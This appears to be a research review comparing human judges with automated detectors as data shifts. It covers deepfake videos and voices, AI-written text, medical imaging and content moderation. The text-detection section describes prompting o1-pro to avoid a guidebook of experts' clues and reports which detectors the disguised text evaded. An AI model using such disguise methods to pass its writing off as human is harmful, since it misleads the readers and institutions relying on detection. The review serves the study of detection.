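People caught about three-quarters of the Grok fakes, although eight of the nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 on them. But people apparently couldn't distinguish real clips from the LTX clips that began with a real frame. They called 25.2% of those LTX clips fake, and 24.0% of the real ones. Three detectors had AUROCs of about 0.8 or higher on the same LTX clips, which contained traces that the detectors could use but people couldn't see. Under the perceptual explanation, people should have no advantage on such clips.

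To find out how much GenD-PE's old training data hurt its performance, the researchers retrained it on clips of official statements from one generator at a time and tested it on casual videos and studio interviews from all seven generators. With its original training, its average AUROC on these scenes was 0.760.

Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised the average to 0.823. The AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok's clips and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo's, even though the detector hadn't trained on either. But it fell from 0.865 to 0.670 on the LTX clips that began with a real frame. Training on Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged at 0.766, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.723. The detector trained on LTX clips even did worse than the original on new clips of the same type. The small amount of data may be partly responsible, since it included only 71 real clips of official statements.

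People's results on the whole collection correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.71, if their impressions of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width. The best retrained detector would therefore be well ahead of the average person, although not on every generator. Much of the detectors' failure came from outdated training, as the researchers conclude. But of the three choices of new training data, one helped, one did almost nothing and one did harm, and a developer would have no clear way to predict these effects from the results.

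### Fake voices

*DF26* muted every clip, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues muted the videos for about half of their students, so neither study reveals much about fake voices. *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, by Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), reports a larger experiment on sound alone. The researchers asked 1,212 people to put on headphones and decide whether each of 20 recordings was of a human or a computer. Each person heard recordings from one of three widely used collections.

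Listeners were right 65% of the time on WaveFake, whose English recordings imitate a single speaker, 71% on ASVspoof2021, which covers more than 100 methods of faking speech, and 81% on FakeAVCeleb, which has celebrity voices cloned with one tool. Taking the majority vote of three listeners raised accuracy by about 5 points, with real and fake recordings weighted equally. As with video, people were better at recognizing real recordings than fakes. On ASVspoof2021, the majority accepted 85% of the real voices and caught 67% of the fake ones.

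Warren and colleagues compared these votes with the results of four detectors. The detectors mistook real voices for fakes significantly more often than people did, though these extra false alarms may only reflect low thresholds for labelling a voice fake. The detectors also missed some fakes that listeners caught because the voice sounded robotic or the recording was poor.

The listeners' explanations show that people rely on shortcuts too. The listeners most often mentioned tone and rhythm, but many had firm beliefs about what a computer couldn't do. Some took an accent, a breath or background laughter as proof of a human speaker. One person who had relied on accents began to doubt the rule partway through the test, and two others who listened for breathing got those recordings wrong. Such rules may have worked on older speech programs, just as a detector's shortcut works on its training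 data, but they stop working when a new program can produce accents and breaths.

People also need to be able to perceive the evidence. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person on videos with sound. The 31 hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time. When only the voice was fake, they caught 90.3% of the fakes. Deaf participants without cochlear implants caught 41.2%, no more often than they mistook real clips for fakes. The study did not compare people with detectors, but it suggests that tests on silent five-second clips may understate how well hearing people can do with a complete recording.

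### Why the reviews disagree

Earlier research is mixed on whether people or detectors do better. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and found that people outperformed AI models in some and did worse in others. They did not combine the results because the studies measured accuracy in too many different ways. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, cited in *DF26*, covered 56 papers and found human accuracy near chance. Groh and colleagues found that people and a leading detector were about equally accurate on videos.

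The 2026 experiments suggest that results vary so much because human accuracy depends heavily on whether a fake has visible or audible flaws, while detector accuracy depends heavily on the training data. The choice of fakes and detectors can therefore favour either side. Testing an old detector on clumsy face swaps favours people, while detectors do better on polished images from a family of generators represented in their training data.

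The tests also differ from ordinary viewing. About half the clips in the 2026 comparisons were fake, and participants knew they were judging authenticity. Postiglione and colleagues point out that someone scrolling through social media isn't looking for fakes, rarely sees one and gives each video less attention. Their 78% therefore probably overestimates how often people would notice a face swap in daily life.

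These comparisons may underestimate how well professional investigators do. The judges were students or members of the public, and most of them saw only a short clip. A forensic analyst can examine a file frame by frame and search for the original recording. Chandra and colleagues' figure of at least 90% for such experts is an inference rather than a test result, so it doesn't settle the question.

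## Who recognises AI-written text when the writing model changes?

An AI-written article can be fluent and free of obvious flaws, unlike a deepfake video, which may flicker or blur. Developers release new writing models every few months, so a text detector soon has to judge writing unlike its training data. In tests published in 2025, a small group of experienced AI users recognised such writing almost perfectly. Several detectors failed, but the best commercial one did nearly as well as the group. By late 2026, general-purpose models had matched a newer version of that detector, and it is unclear whether people still have an advantage.

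### Novices and experienced users

The best evidence for human readers comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles, in five batches of 60, and judge whether a person or an AI model wrote each one. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote the other half, producing its own version of each real article from the headline, subtitle and approximate length. The readers didn't see the headlines, which would have let them match the pairs, and weren't told which of their answers were right.

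Five people read the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four were novices, who either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about half of the human ones as AI-written, so they were practically guessing. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and made two mistakes in 60 articles.

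Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background, making a group of five experts. On the same batch, the experts flagged on average 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. One of the novices also used AI tools every day, but not for writing, so frequent use alone may not be enough to make someone good at recognising AI text.

### A new model and disguised text

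The experts might have learned GPT-4o's habits, so the researchers changed how the AI articles were produced in the other four batches. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which four of the five experts had never used, wrote one batch. For another, GPT-4o paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. The researchers then switched to o1-pro, a reasoning model new to all the experts. For the last batch, they paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it.

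The table shows the share of AI articles that the experts and some of the detectors caught. Pangram and GPTZero are trained detectors sold commercially. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are free programs that use language models to measure how predictable a text is. The last row shows results for GPT-4o used as a general-purpose judge.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles flagged, all batches |
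|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert 3 alone | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 97% | 57% | 87% | 23% | 2% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 100% | 93% | 100% | 57% | 7% | 7% |

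The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, labelling an o1-pro text as human. All five automated detectors in the table caught every AI article in the first batch, but four of them missed more than half of the disguised ones. Only Pangram did nearly as well on those as on the first batch. A version of Pangram trained on disguised text caught 97% of the AI articles in the last batch but also flagged 10% of the human ones.

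Some of the other detectors might have done better with a lower threshold, because they flagged so few human articles. The study doesn't report AUROCs, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure a new threshold would have fixed.

Expert 3's results show how suddenly a person's skill at detection can go out of date. This expert treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, which did no harm on the first three batches. But o1-pro often wrote informally, and the expert's detection rate fell to 17% and then to zero.

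### Five votes against one detector

The study's title mentions only frequent use of ChatGPT, but its experts also had to pass a test. According to an appendix, the researchers recruited ten editors and writers who often used language models and gave each five hard articles from the first batch. Five people got at least four right, and four of those five went on to score at least 90% on the whole batch, so six of the ten didn't qualify despite having the right experience.

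The experts' scores on the first batch are therefore partly due to selection. But selection can't explain the main result, because the later batches used new articles and the vote made only one error in those 240. Because of the selection, the result describes people who have passed a screening test, not frequent users in general.

The study also compared five experts as a group with one detector at a time. Individually, the experts caught 87% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones. By the study's figures, even the best expert made 12 mistakes in 300 articles, while Pangram, the best detector, made six.

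Voting helped because the experts relied on different clues. In the last batch, expert 3 missed every AI article and expert 1 flagged 23% of the human ones as AI, yet the majority vote was right on every article. The researchers didn't combine the detectors in the same way.

The sample is also too small to show whether the experts' vote is more accurate than Pangram, since one error against six could easily be chance. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but a group with a true false positive rate of 2% would do the same about one time in twenty. Those articles were all by professional writers and editors, so the study can't show how often the experts would mistake the writing of a student or someone using a second language for AI text.

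### What the experts noticed

The experts explained every verdict in writing. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%. They looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for lists of exactly three things. They were suspicious when every person quoted in an article sounded the same, or when the ending was vague and optimistic. One expert paid attention to names. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

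The novices considered some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more small errors.

The experts relied on different clues as the writing changed. They mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for the ordinary o1-pro articles but only 42% for the disguised ones. They noticed instead that journalists repeat "says", while o1-pro tended to use "notes" or "explains", and that the disguised articles used titles such as "Dr." unusually often. They were also less confident, giving 15% of their verdicts on the last batch the lowest rating.

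This flexibility may be why the vote stayed accurate. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge the articles using the guidebook, it caught only 3% of the disguised ones. However, the test put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because o1-pro had used the same guidebook to decide what to avoid.

### Most people do much worse

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. Of the review's 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were reliably above 50%.

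Knowing the subject didn't seem to help much. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Experienced oral surgeons judged 54% of manuscripts in their own field correctly, and trainee teachers judged 49.9% of school essays correctly. The review lists these participants by profession, not by how much AI text they had read or edited, which is the experience that seemed to matter in the 2025 experiment.

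Two people in the review who assessed applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Their scores aren't among the two reliable results because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters, not the number of texts they read. With two raters, even a perfect score has an interval that reaches down to about 34%. By this method, the five experts in the 2025 experiment wouldn't clearly beat chance either, although they averaged 91% accuracy over 300 articles each. The review is good evidence that the typical reader does poorly, but its method can hardly identify small groups of skilled readers.

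### How detectors fail on unfamiliar writing

Text detectors can fail even when nobody is trying to fool them. Shen and colleagues trained the same simple detector on one collection of texts at a time and tested it on the others. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, a detector trained on scientific peer reviews caught 99.9% of AI-written reviews but only 3.4% of the AI texts in *MAGE*, which covers ten kinds of writing. Its AUROC on *MAGE* was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

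Detectors sometimes worked well on collections they weren't trained on. The detector trained on *MAGE* caught about 90% of the AI answers in an early collection of ChatGPT output, but only 4% of the AI texts in a collection of academic writing.

Training the detector on several collections of text helped, but it still did far worse on a collection left out of training than it would have after training on that collection. A few labelled examples of the unfamiliar text also helped. Across ten unfamiliar kinds of text, the original detector caught an average of 59% of AI texts at the 1% false positive rate. Shen and colleagues raised the average to 69% by combining the original detector with a version adapted to each kind using 20 examples.

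Two other papers also found that detectors perform poorly on new material. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li) tested seven popular detectors on unfamiliar subjects, datasets and writing models. In *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026), Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each caught about 6% of AI-written peer reviews at a 1% false positive rate.

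Specialised detectors did much better on the same reviews. Duarte and colleagues built one that compares a review's claims with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper, because AI models tend to raise the same points while people raise more unusual ones. It had an AUROC of 0.999, although they had trained it on reviews from the same conferences.

The meaning of the label can change too. In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICML banned all use of language models in peer reviews, but in 2026 it allowed reviewers to polish their writing with them. A detector that flags any AI-edited text might have suited the old rule, but under the new one it would flag reviewers who followed the rules. The detector of Duarte and colleagues treats polished reviews as a separate class and misclassified fewer than 3.5% of them as fully AI-written.

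False accusations are often the most serious errors, and Shen and colleagues' overconfident detector made many of them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and found that changes invisible to a reader could make some detectors flag nearly all the human texts. One detector also flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, while another stayed steady at every length. For eight of the nine detectors, which model wrote the text affected performance more than any alteration did.

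### General-purpose models catch up

GPT-4o was a poor judge of disguised text in the 2025 experiment, but later general-purpose models are far better at recognising AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models released since July 2024, giving each the same instruction and one text at a time, without web access. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was 55% accurate at judging who had written the prose. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. These averages include a difficult group of human texts that AI had polished, sometimes very lightly.

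The researchers also ran ten of the models on a collection of more than 36,000 documents, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Carbon flagged one. Not all of the cheaper models were as accurate on human texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged about 2% of them.

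Most of these documents were public, so they might have been in the models' training data. To check, Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 200 stories newer than their training data, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tested detectors on 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. Nobody knew for certain who had written these, so the researchers compared the models' classifications with Pangram's. The leading models' classifications matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of the articles, though both could be wrong about the same article.

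The models might also have been using dates as a shortcut. In about one in ten of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than AI writing tools. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the verdicts of the three leading models they tested hardly changed, so these models don't seem to depend much on dates.

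The improvement probably comes from experience, an explanation that also fits the human experts. Desai and colleagues point out that models now train on web text that includes a lot of AI writing. They cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026.

New writing models may also resemble old ones. When Claude Fable 5.2 was asked to name the source of AI-written texts, it chose the right company for 99.8% of those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But it correctly named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead. If a company's models keep a similar writing style from one version to the next, a new release is only partly unfamiliar to a judge that knows the earlier ones. That might also explain how the experts could recognise text by o1-pro.

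One of the study's researchers works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits, and another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The main finding does not favour Pangram, since it suggests that customers could use a general-purpose model instead. But the study relies on Pangram to classify the news articles, and it leaves Pangram out of the results on AI-polished text because the company defines such text differently. It also cites a September 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

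Imitation may still be a weakness for AI detectors. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that detectors rarely flagged human writing but sometimes missed AI text written in the style of real authors.

### Do people still have an advantage?

No published study appears to compare experienced readers with the general-purpose models of late 2026 on the same texts. All three researchers from the 2025 experiment also worked on the December 2026 study, but it reports no comparison with human judges.

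People have little room left to outperform the best models on ordinary, undisguised text. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of AI-written articles with a single false alarm, while the average expert in 2025 detected 87% with a 6% false alarm rate, although the articles and writing models were different. A vote of five experts might still match the best models, but nobody has shown that it would beat them.

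The evidence for human judges was strongest on disguised text, where most detectors failed but the experts' vote did not. But that result is based on 30 articles by a model that is now about two years old. Writing models have changed a great deal since then, and the experts may have learned new clues or kept trusting old ones, as expert 3 did.

Paying people to judge text costs far more than using a model. Russell and colleagues paid about $2.80 for each reading, or $14 for a vote of five, and their readers judged 8 to 12 articles an hour. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than three cents per document, and its accuracy on prose was close to that of the best models. People could still be worth the money when they know something that isn't in the text. For example, a teacher can compare an essay with the student's earlier work or ask the student to explain the argument. Neither experiment gave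 its judges that kind of evidence.

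## Do doctors hold up better than imaging AI on unfamiliar patients and diseases?

Doctors have generally done better than specialised imaging models both on scans from a new site or machine, where the diseases are the same but the images look different, and on diseases missing from the training data. At new sites, the doctors' lead has ranged from slight to large, and a little retraining of the model can remove most of it. On diseases missing from training, the models failed badly, but the doctors did poorly too. The best of the newer, general-purpose models have nearly matched radiologists' accuracy on difficult scans, but they are further behind in identifying when they might be wrong.

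### The same disease on another scanner

Alis, Yergin and colleagues (2021) ran a clear test of the first kind in *Inter-vendor performance of deep learning in segmenting acute ischemic lesions*. After a stroke, doctors may measure the damaged part of the brain by tracing it by hand on an MRI scan. The researchers collected scans of 6,937 stroke patients from six hospitals, three with Siemens scanners and three with GE scanners. They trained one model to do the tracing on Siemens scans and another to do it on GE scans.

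They scored each tracing with the Dice coefficient, which measures its overlap with a reference tracing:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both tracings) / (pixels in the first + pixels in the second)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. If each tracing covers 100 pixels and the two share 86, the score is 2 × 86 / 200 = 0.86. The table gives the median scores on patients held back for testing.

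| | Siemens scans | GE scans |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Siemens scans | 0.858 | 0.734 |
| Model trained on GE scans | 0.756 | 0.857 |
| Radiologist | 0.868 | 0.867 |

On the familiar scanner make, each model scored about the same as the radiologist. On the other make, both models' scores dropped by at least 0.1, while the radiologist did equally well on both. The researchers then briefly retrained each model on 300 to 400 patients from the unfamiliar make, which raised the scores there to 0.832 for the Siemens model and 0.846 for the GE model. Alis and colleagues call these results non-inferior to the radiologist's, but they only failed to find a significant difference, which is weaker evidence.

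The comparison used only one radiologist, the study's first author. The scans from the new scanners also came from different hospitals, whose own neuroradiologists had drawn the reference tracings. A model learns the drawing habits of whoever traced its training scans, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about where the edge of a lesion lies. The radiologist hadn't learned from either set of tracings, and so hadn't picked up either group's habits. Every patient in the test had a visible lesion, so the scores don't measure false alarms on healthy brains.

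In *Elbow trauma in children*, Rozwag, Valentini and colleagues (2023) trained models to find injuries in X-rays taken on one machine at a French hospital. On new patients from the same machine, the two best models were right for 95.8% and 90.5% of patients. On 120 patients X-rayed on a different make of machine, they were right for 82.5% and 69.2%. Eight radiologists, half of them still in training, averaged about 85% on those 120 patients. They averaged higher than both models there, but would have looked worse than both if the models had been tested only on the first machine. The radiologists didn't read the first set of X-rays, so we can't tell whether their accuracy also changed between machines.

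The better model trailed the radiologists by about 3 percentage points, or four patients, which could easily be chance. The weaker model caught 54 of the 59 injured children, a higher share than the radiologists did, but it also flagged 32 of the 61 uninjured ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.793, so a new threshold would not have restored its earlier performance. This drop could not have been predicted from the first results, where the better model's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.983. The weaker model received the whole X-ray, while the better one received only the area around the elbow. The weaker model may have relied on shortcuts elsewhere in the image, like the metal tokens in Zech's chest X-rays, although the researchers didn't test for this.

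Other models have lost less performance on outside data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for recent studies that had tested the same model on data from its original source and on data from elsewhere. Of the 318 papers they screened, 211 had no outside test, and only six met all their criteria. In those six, the median drop in AUROC was about 0.03. One model that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

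The worst result in the review came from a model that detects neck fractures. In a group of older patients, it still caught about 85% of fractures, but the share of uninjured people it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. If the only problem had been that the threshold was too low for these patients, the model would also have caught more fractures. More likely, older people's healthy spines looked more like fractured ones. Radiologists may also find these spines harder to read, but Suleman and colleagues did not compare the model with doctors.

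Six studies are a small sample for estimating a typical figure, and the review contains at least one error, as its table describes a model for throat scans as a prostate cancer detector. An earlier review it cites, which covered 86 algorithms, is probably a better guide. In that review, 81% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, and AUROC fell by at least 0.10 for nearly a quarter of them.

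### A machine sits the radiologists' exam

British radiologists must pass an exam in which they read 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and get at least 27 right. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 2022) gave ten mock exams to 26 radiologists who had passed the real one within the past year. They also gave the same 300 X-rays to Smarturgences, a commercial tool then used at more than ten European institutions. Its developer had trained it on over 600,000 X-rays to find seven kinds of abnormality, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs.

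The tool gave no reading for 41 of the 300 X-rays because they showed parts of the body, such as the skull or abdomen, that it wasn't designed for. On the other 259, it was right 79.5% of the time and the average radiologist 84.8%. If the 41 unread X-rays count as wrong answers for the tool, the figures for all 300 are 68.7% and 85.2%. The second comparison follows the rules of the exam, but it penalises the tool for skipping X-rays it wasn't designed to read, which a hospital would want it to do.

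On the X-rays it did read, the tool caught 84% of the abnormal ones, the same as the radiologists, but it wrongly flagged 25% of the normal ones, while the radiologists flagged 13%. A stricter threshold would not have made the tool as accurate as they were. When Shelmerdine and colleagues counted only the findings the tool marked as certain, its false positive rate fell below 10%, but it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays and its accuracy stayed at 79%.

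The tool could detect and reject X-rays of unfamiliar body parts, but not X-rays showing unfamiliar diseases. One patient's pelvis had Paget's disease, which thickens and distorts bone. All but one of the 26 radiologists spotted it. The tool had been built to read pelvic X-rays but not to find Paget's disease, and it reported the image as normal.

The researchers didn't run the tool on X-rays like those in its training data, so we can't tell from the exam how much of its lower score came from distribution shift. The mock exams were also hard, and the average radiologist passed only four of the ten. Most of the radiologists misread the same 20 X-rays. The tool read ten of those correctly, mainly images of hands and feet, which have many small bones to check.

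### Diseases missing from the training data

A single case of Paget's disease is only an anecdote. The best test comes from a 2019 competition to build skin-cancer classifiers, described in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). The organisers gave the teams 25,331 magnified skin images to train on, in eight categories that included moles, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The test images also included a ninth category of scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions absent from the training images. The teams knew that such images were coming and that their algorithms should label them "not trained".

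Almost all the algorithms failed at this. The best 25 correctly classified 11% of the ninth group on average, the same as random guessing among nine categories. They labelled 47% of the group as cancer, most often basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many scars and inflamed patches. A clinic that acted on those labels would have biopsied many people unnecessarily.

An ordinary classifier has nowhere to put such an image. It divides a total probability of 1 among the categories it was trained on, so a scar has to come out as some mixture of the eight. Some teams tried to use the spread of the probabilities as a warning, measured by the Shannon entropy:

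H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of category i. H is about 2.08 when all eight categories are equally likely, and below 0.1 when one category has 99% of the probability. A high value should mean that the image doesn't clearly belong to any category. But the method works only if unfamiliar images produce spread-out probabilities, and a pink scar may get a high score for basal cell carcinoma. The winning team instead collected pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts and trained on those as a ninth category. The top algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of the group. Warts and cysts may have been too different from the scars and inflamed skin in the test.

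Eighteen dermatologists sorted a sample of the same test images. They labelled 26% of the unfamiliar ninth group correctly, compared with 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better on most of the eight familiar categories, so a test restricted to those would have favoured them. The top three algorithms recognised 91% of the basal cell carcinomas and 76% of the moles, while the dermatologists recognised 70% and 56%.

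The result fits the idea that people also rely on past cases but have seen a wider range of them. Dermatologists see scars and eczema routinely, so these images were out-of-distribution only for the algorithms. The competition therefore can't show how well dermatologists would handle a disease that was new to them too. Even though they knew these conditions, they put three-quarters of the images in the wrong category. That may be partly because they had practised only on images from the eight training categories and had never used the ninth label.

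A model can do worse on a second dataset just because the cases are harder. Combalia and colleagues also found that the best algorithm's score, averaged over the categories, was 82.0% on test images from Vienna but 58.8% on those from Barcelona. Unfamiliar hospitals had little to do with this drop, since the training data included images from both places. The Barcelona collection was meant to be closer to ordinary practice, with more awkward lesions and poorer pictures.

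More recent models have narrowed the gap on realistic skin cases. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), Anriot and colleagues compared 652 physicians with three AI systems on 1,117 cases from everyday practice, including rare and atypical ones. According to EMJ's *Experts Outperform AI in Real-World Skin Cancer Detection*, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience gave the right diagnosis in 74.2% of cases, and an older image network was right in 56.7%. PanDerm, a newer model with much broader training, reached 72.2%, ahead of doctors with less than three years' experience, at 68.2%. These figures cover all the cases together, so they don't show how accurate PanDerm was on diseases that were rare or absent in its training data.

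Whether doctors or AI do better also depends on the task. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that AI did better than the doctors when the task was only to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of malignant and benign lesions it got right, was 0.82. But AI correctly identified 94% to 97% of the benign lesions, which implies it caught only about 70% of the malignant ones. The doctors missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Balanced accuracy weights these two errors equally, though few patients would consider a false alarm as bad as a missed cancer.

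### General-purpose models on difficult scans

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of diagnoses, so it can at least name a disease that isn't on a specialised tool's list. CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, tests such models on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a collection of difficult cases. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and the best model about 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, above the 45% that trainee radiologists had scored, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

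The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But on the main score, which also takes confidence into account, the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

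For each case, the reader gives a diagnosis and a confidence level or answers "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The 200 cases are worth 10 points each, for a maximum of 2,000. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would earn 1,200 points and lose 800, for a total score of 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

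Several models lost points this way, especially open-weight and medical models, which attempted nearly every case. This weakness would matter more than raw accuracy to a hospital that wanted a machine to hand its uncertain cases to a radiologist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to pass a case on.

RadLE measures difficulty more directly than unfamiliarity, because outsiders don't know which diseases and images these models saw in training. Its results also go out of date quickly. Gemini's jump to 51% came two months after the first test, and the published ranking for the second version includes Claude Fable 5 but not version 5.2, which followed in November 2026. The radiologists' small lead in accuracy may already be gone.

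*ClinEdge* (2026) contains 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, that clinicians chose because they expected pattern matching to fail on them. In some, the patient's history conflicts with the scan, and in others the right decision is not to intervene. For several of the multiple-choice questions, the wrong options are answers that AI systems had given earlier. Leading models failed on cases in this set, but because the cases were selected to be hard for AI, the results can't show how often models fail in ordinary practice or how they compare with doctors.

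A striking recent result in favour of AI concerns a skill other than reading images. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study it published in *Science* that month, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

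The score reflects the whole investigation, from choosing questions and tests to fitting the findings together, so it doesn't isolate how well the physicians or the AI read scans. The physicians were also generalists, and outside a simulation they would have sent many such patients to a specialist. Still, the study is evidence against the general claim that doctors cope better with unusual patients.

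### What counts as the right diagnosis, and what the doctors knew

In most of these comparisons, other doctors decided the right answer. For the elbow X-rays, Rozwag used the agreed opinion of two radiologists who looked at the same images. If both missed a faint fracture, a model that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Shelmerdine's group checked its answers with two senior radiologists and used later scans where it had them. *ClinEdge* has a firmer standard because it relies on what happened to each patient, including what surgeons found when they operated.

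The skin competition confirmed its diagnoses in several ways. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed every cancer. For unbiopsied benign lesions, the organisers could use unanimous agreement among at least three dermatologists, monitoring over time or a special kind of microscopy. The ninth group was mostly benign, so many of its labels probably came from dermatologists' agreement. Requiring unanimity removes the images that dermatologists disagree about, so the rest should be easier for other dermatologists. This could have widened their lead over the algorithms somewhat, although a score of 26% doesn't suggest an easy test.

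Missing information put the doctors at a disadvantage. The mock exams, like the real one, gave no clinical details, while a radiologist at work usually knows why a doctor ordered the X-ray. The elbow readers couldn't look at earlier or later scans. The dermatologists in the competition judged still pictures and couldn't ask whether a spot had grown or what had caused a scar.

None of these experiments had the same doctors read the same images with and without a patient history, so we don't know how much the lack of one handicaps them. The effect may be modest in the average case. Anriot's cases came with patient details, yet the most experienced dermatologists led PanDerm's image-only version by just 2 points. In Alur and colleagues' study of patients with internal bleeding, doctors' extra knowledge also added little on average. A history should help most when it contradicts what the scan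 seems to show, as in some *ClinEdge* cases.

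## Do human moderators catch what automated filters miss?

When a platform changes its rules, human moderators can apply the new version the same day, while a trained filter needs new training examples. But a general-purpose model can also read the new rules. In a 2025 test on videos, professional reviewers were more accurate than general-purpose models, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The best model missed no more violations than the reviewers did. On large platforms, the number of posts moderators have time to read may matter more than their accuracy.

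### What changes in moderation

Users invent slang, and drug sellers replace words that filters detect with emoji. After an attack or an election, a name that had no special meaning a week earlier can become a taunt. Platforms also have to moderate languages in which they have few labelled examples. Much of this is covariate shift, but when a word becomes an insult, the correct label for sentences containing it also changes.

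When a platform changes its moderation rules, that is concept shift. *Case as Judge* (2026) lists three kinds of change: adding a label, moving the boundary of an existing one, and changing what happens to a certain type of content. The rules are also long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's.

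According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model built to follow written policies, platforms largely forbid frontline moderators to use discretion and write the rules as black-and-white codes so that different moderators reach the same verdict. Specialist teams can consider the purpose of a rule, but they are slow and see only a tiny fraction of cases. A frontline moderator may therefore recognise that a post is harmless and still have to remove it.

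### Filters that react to words

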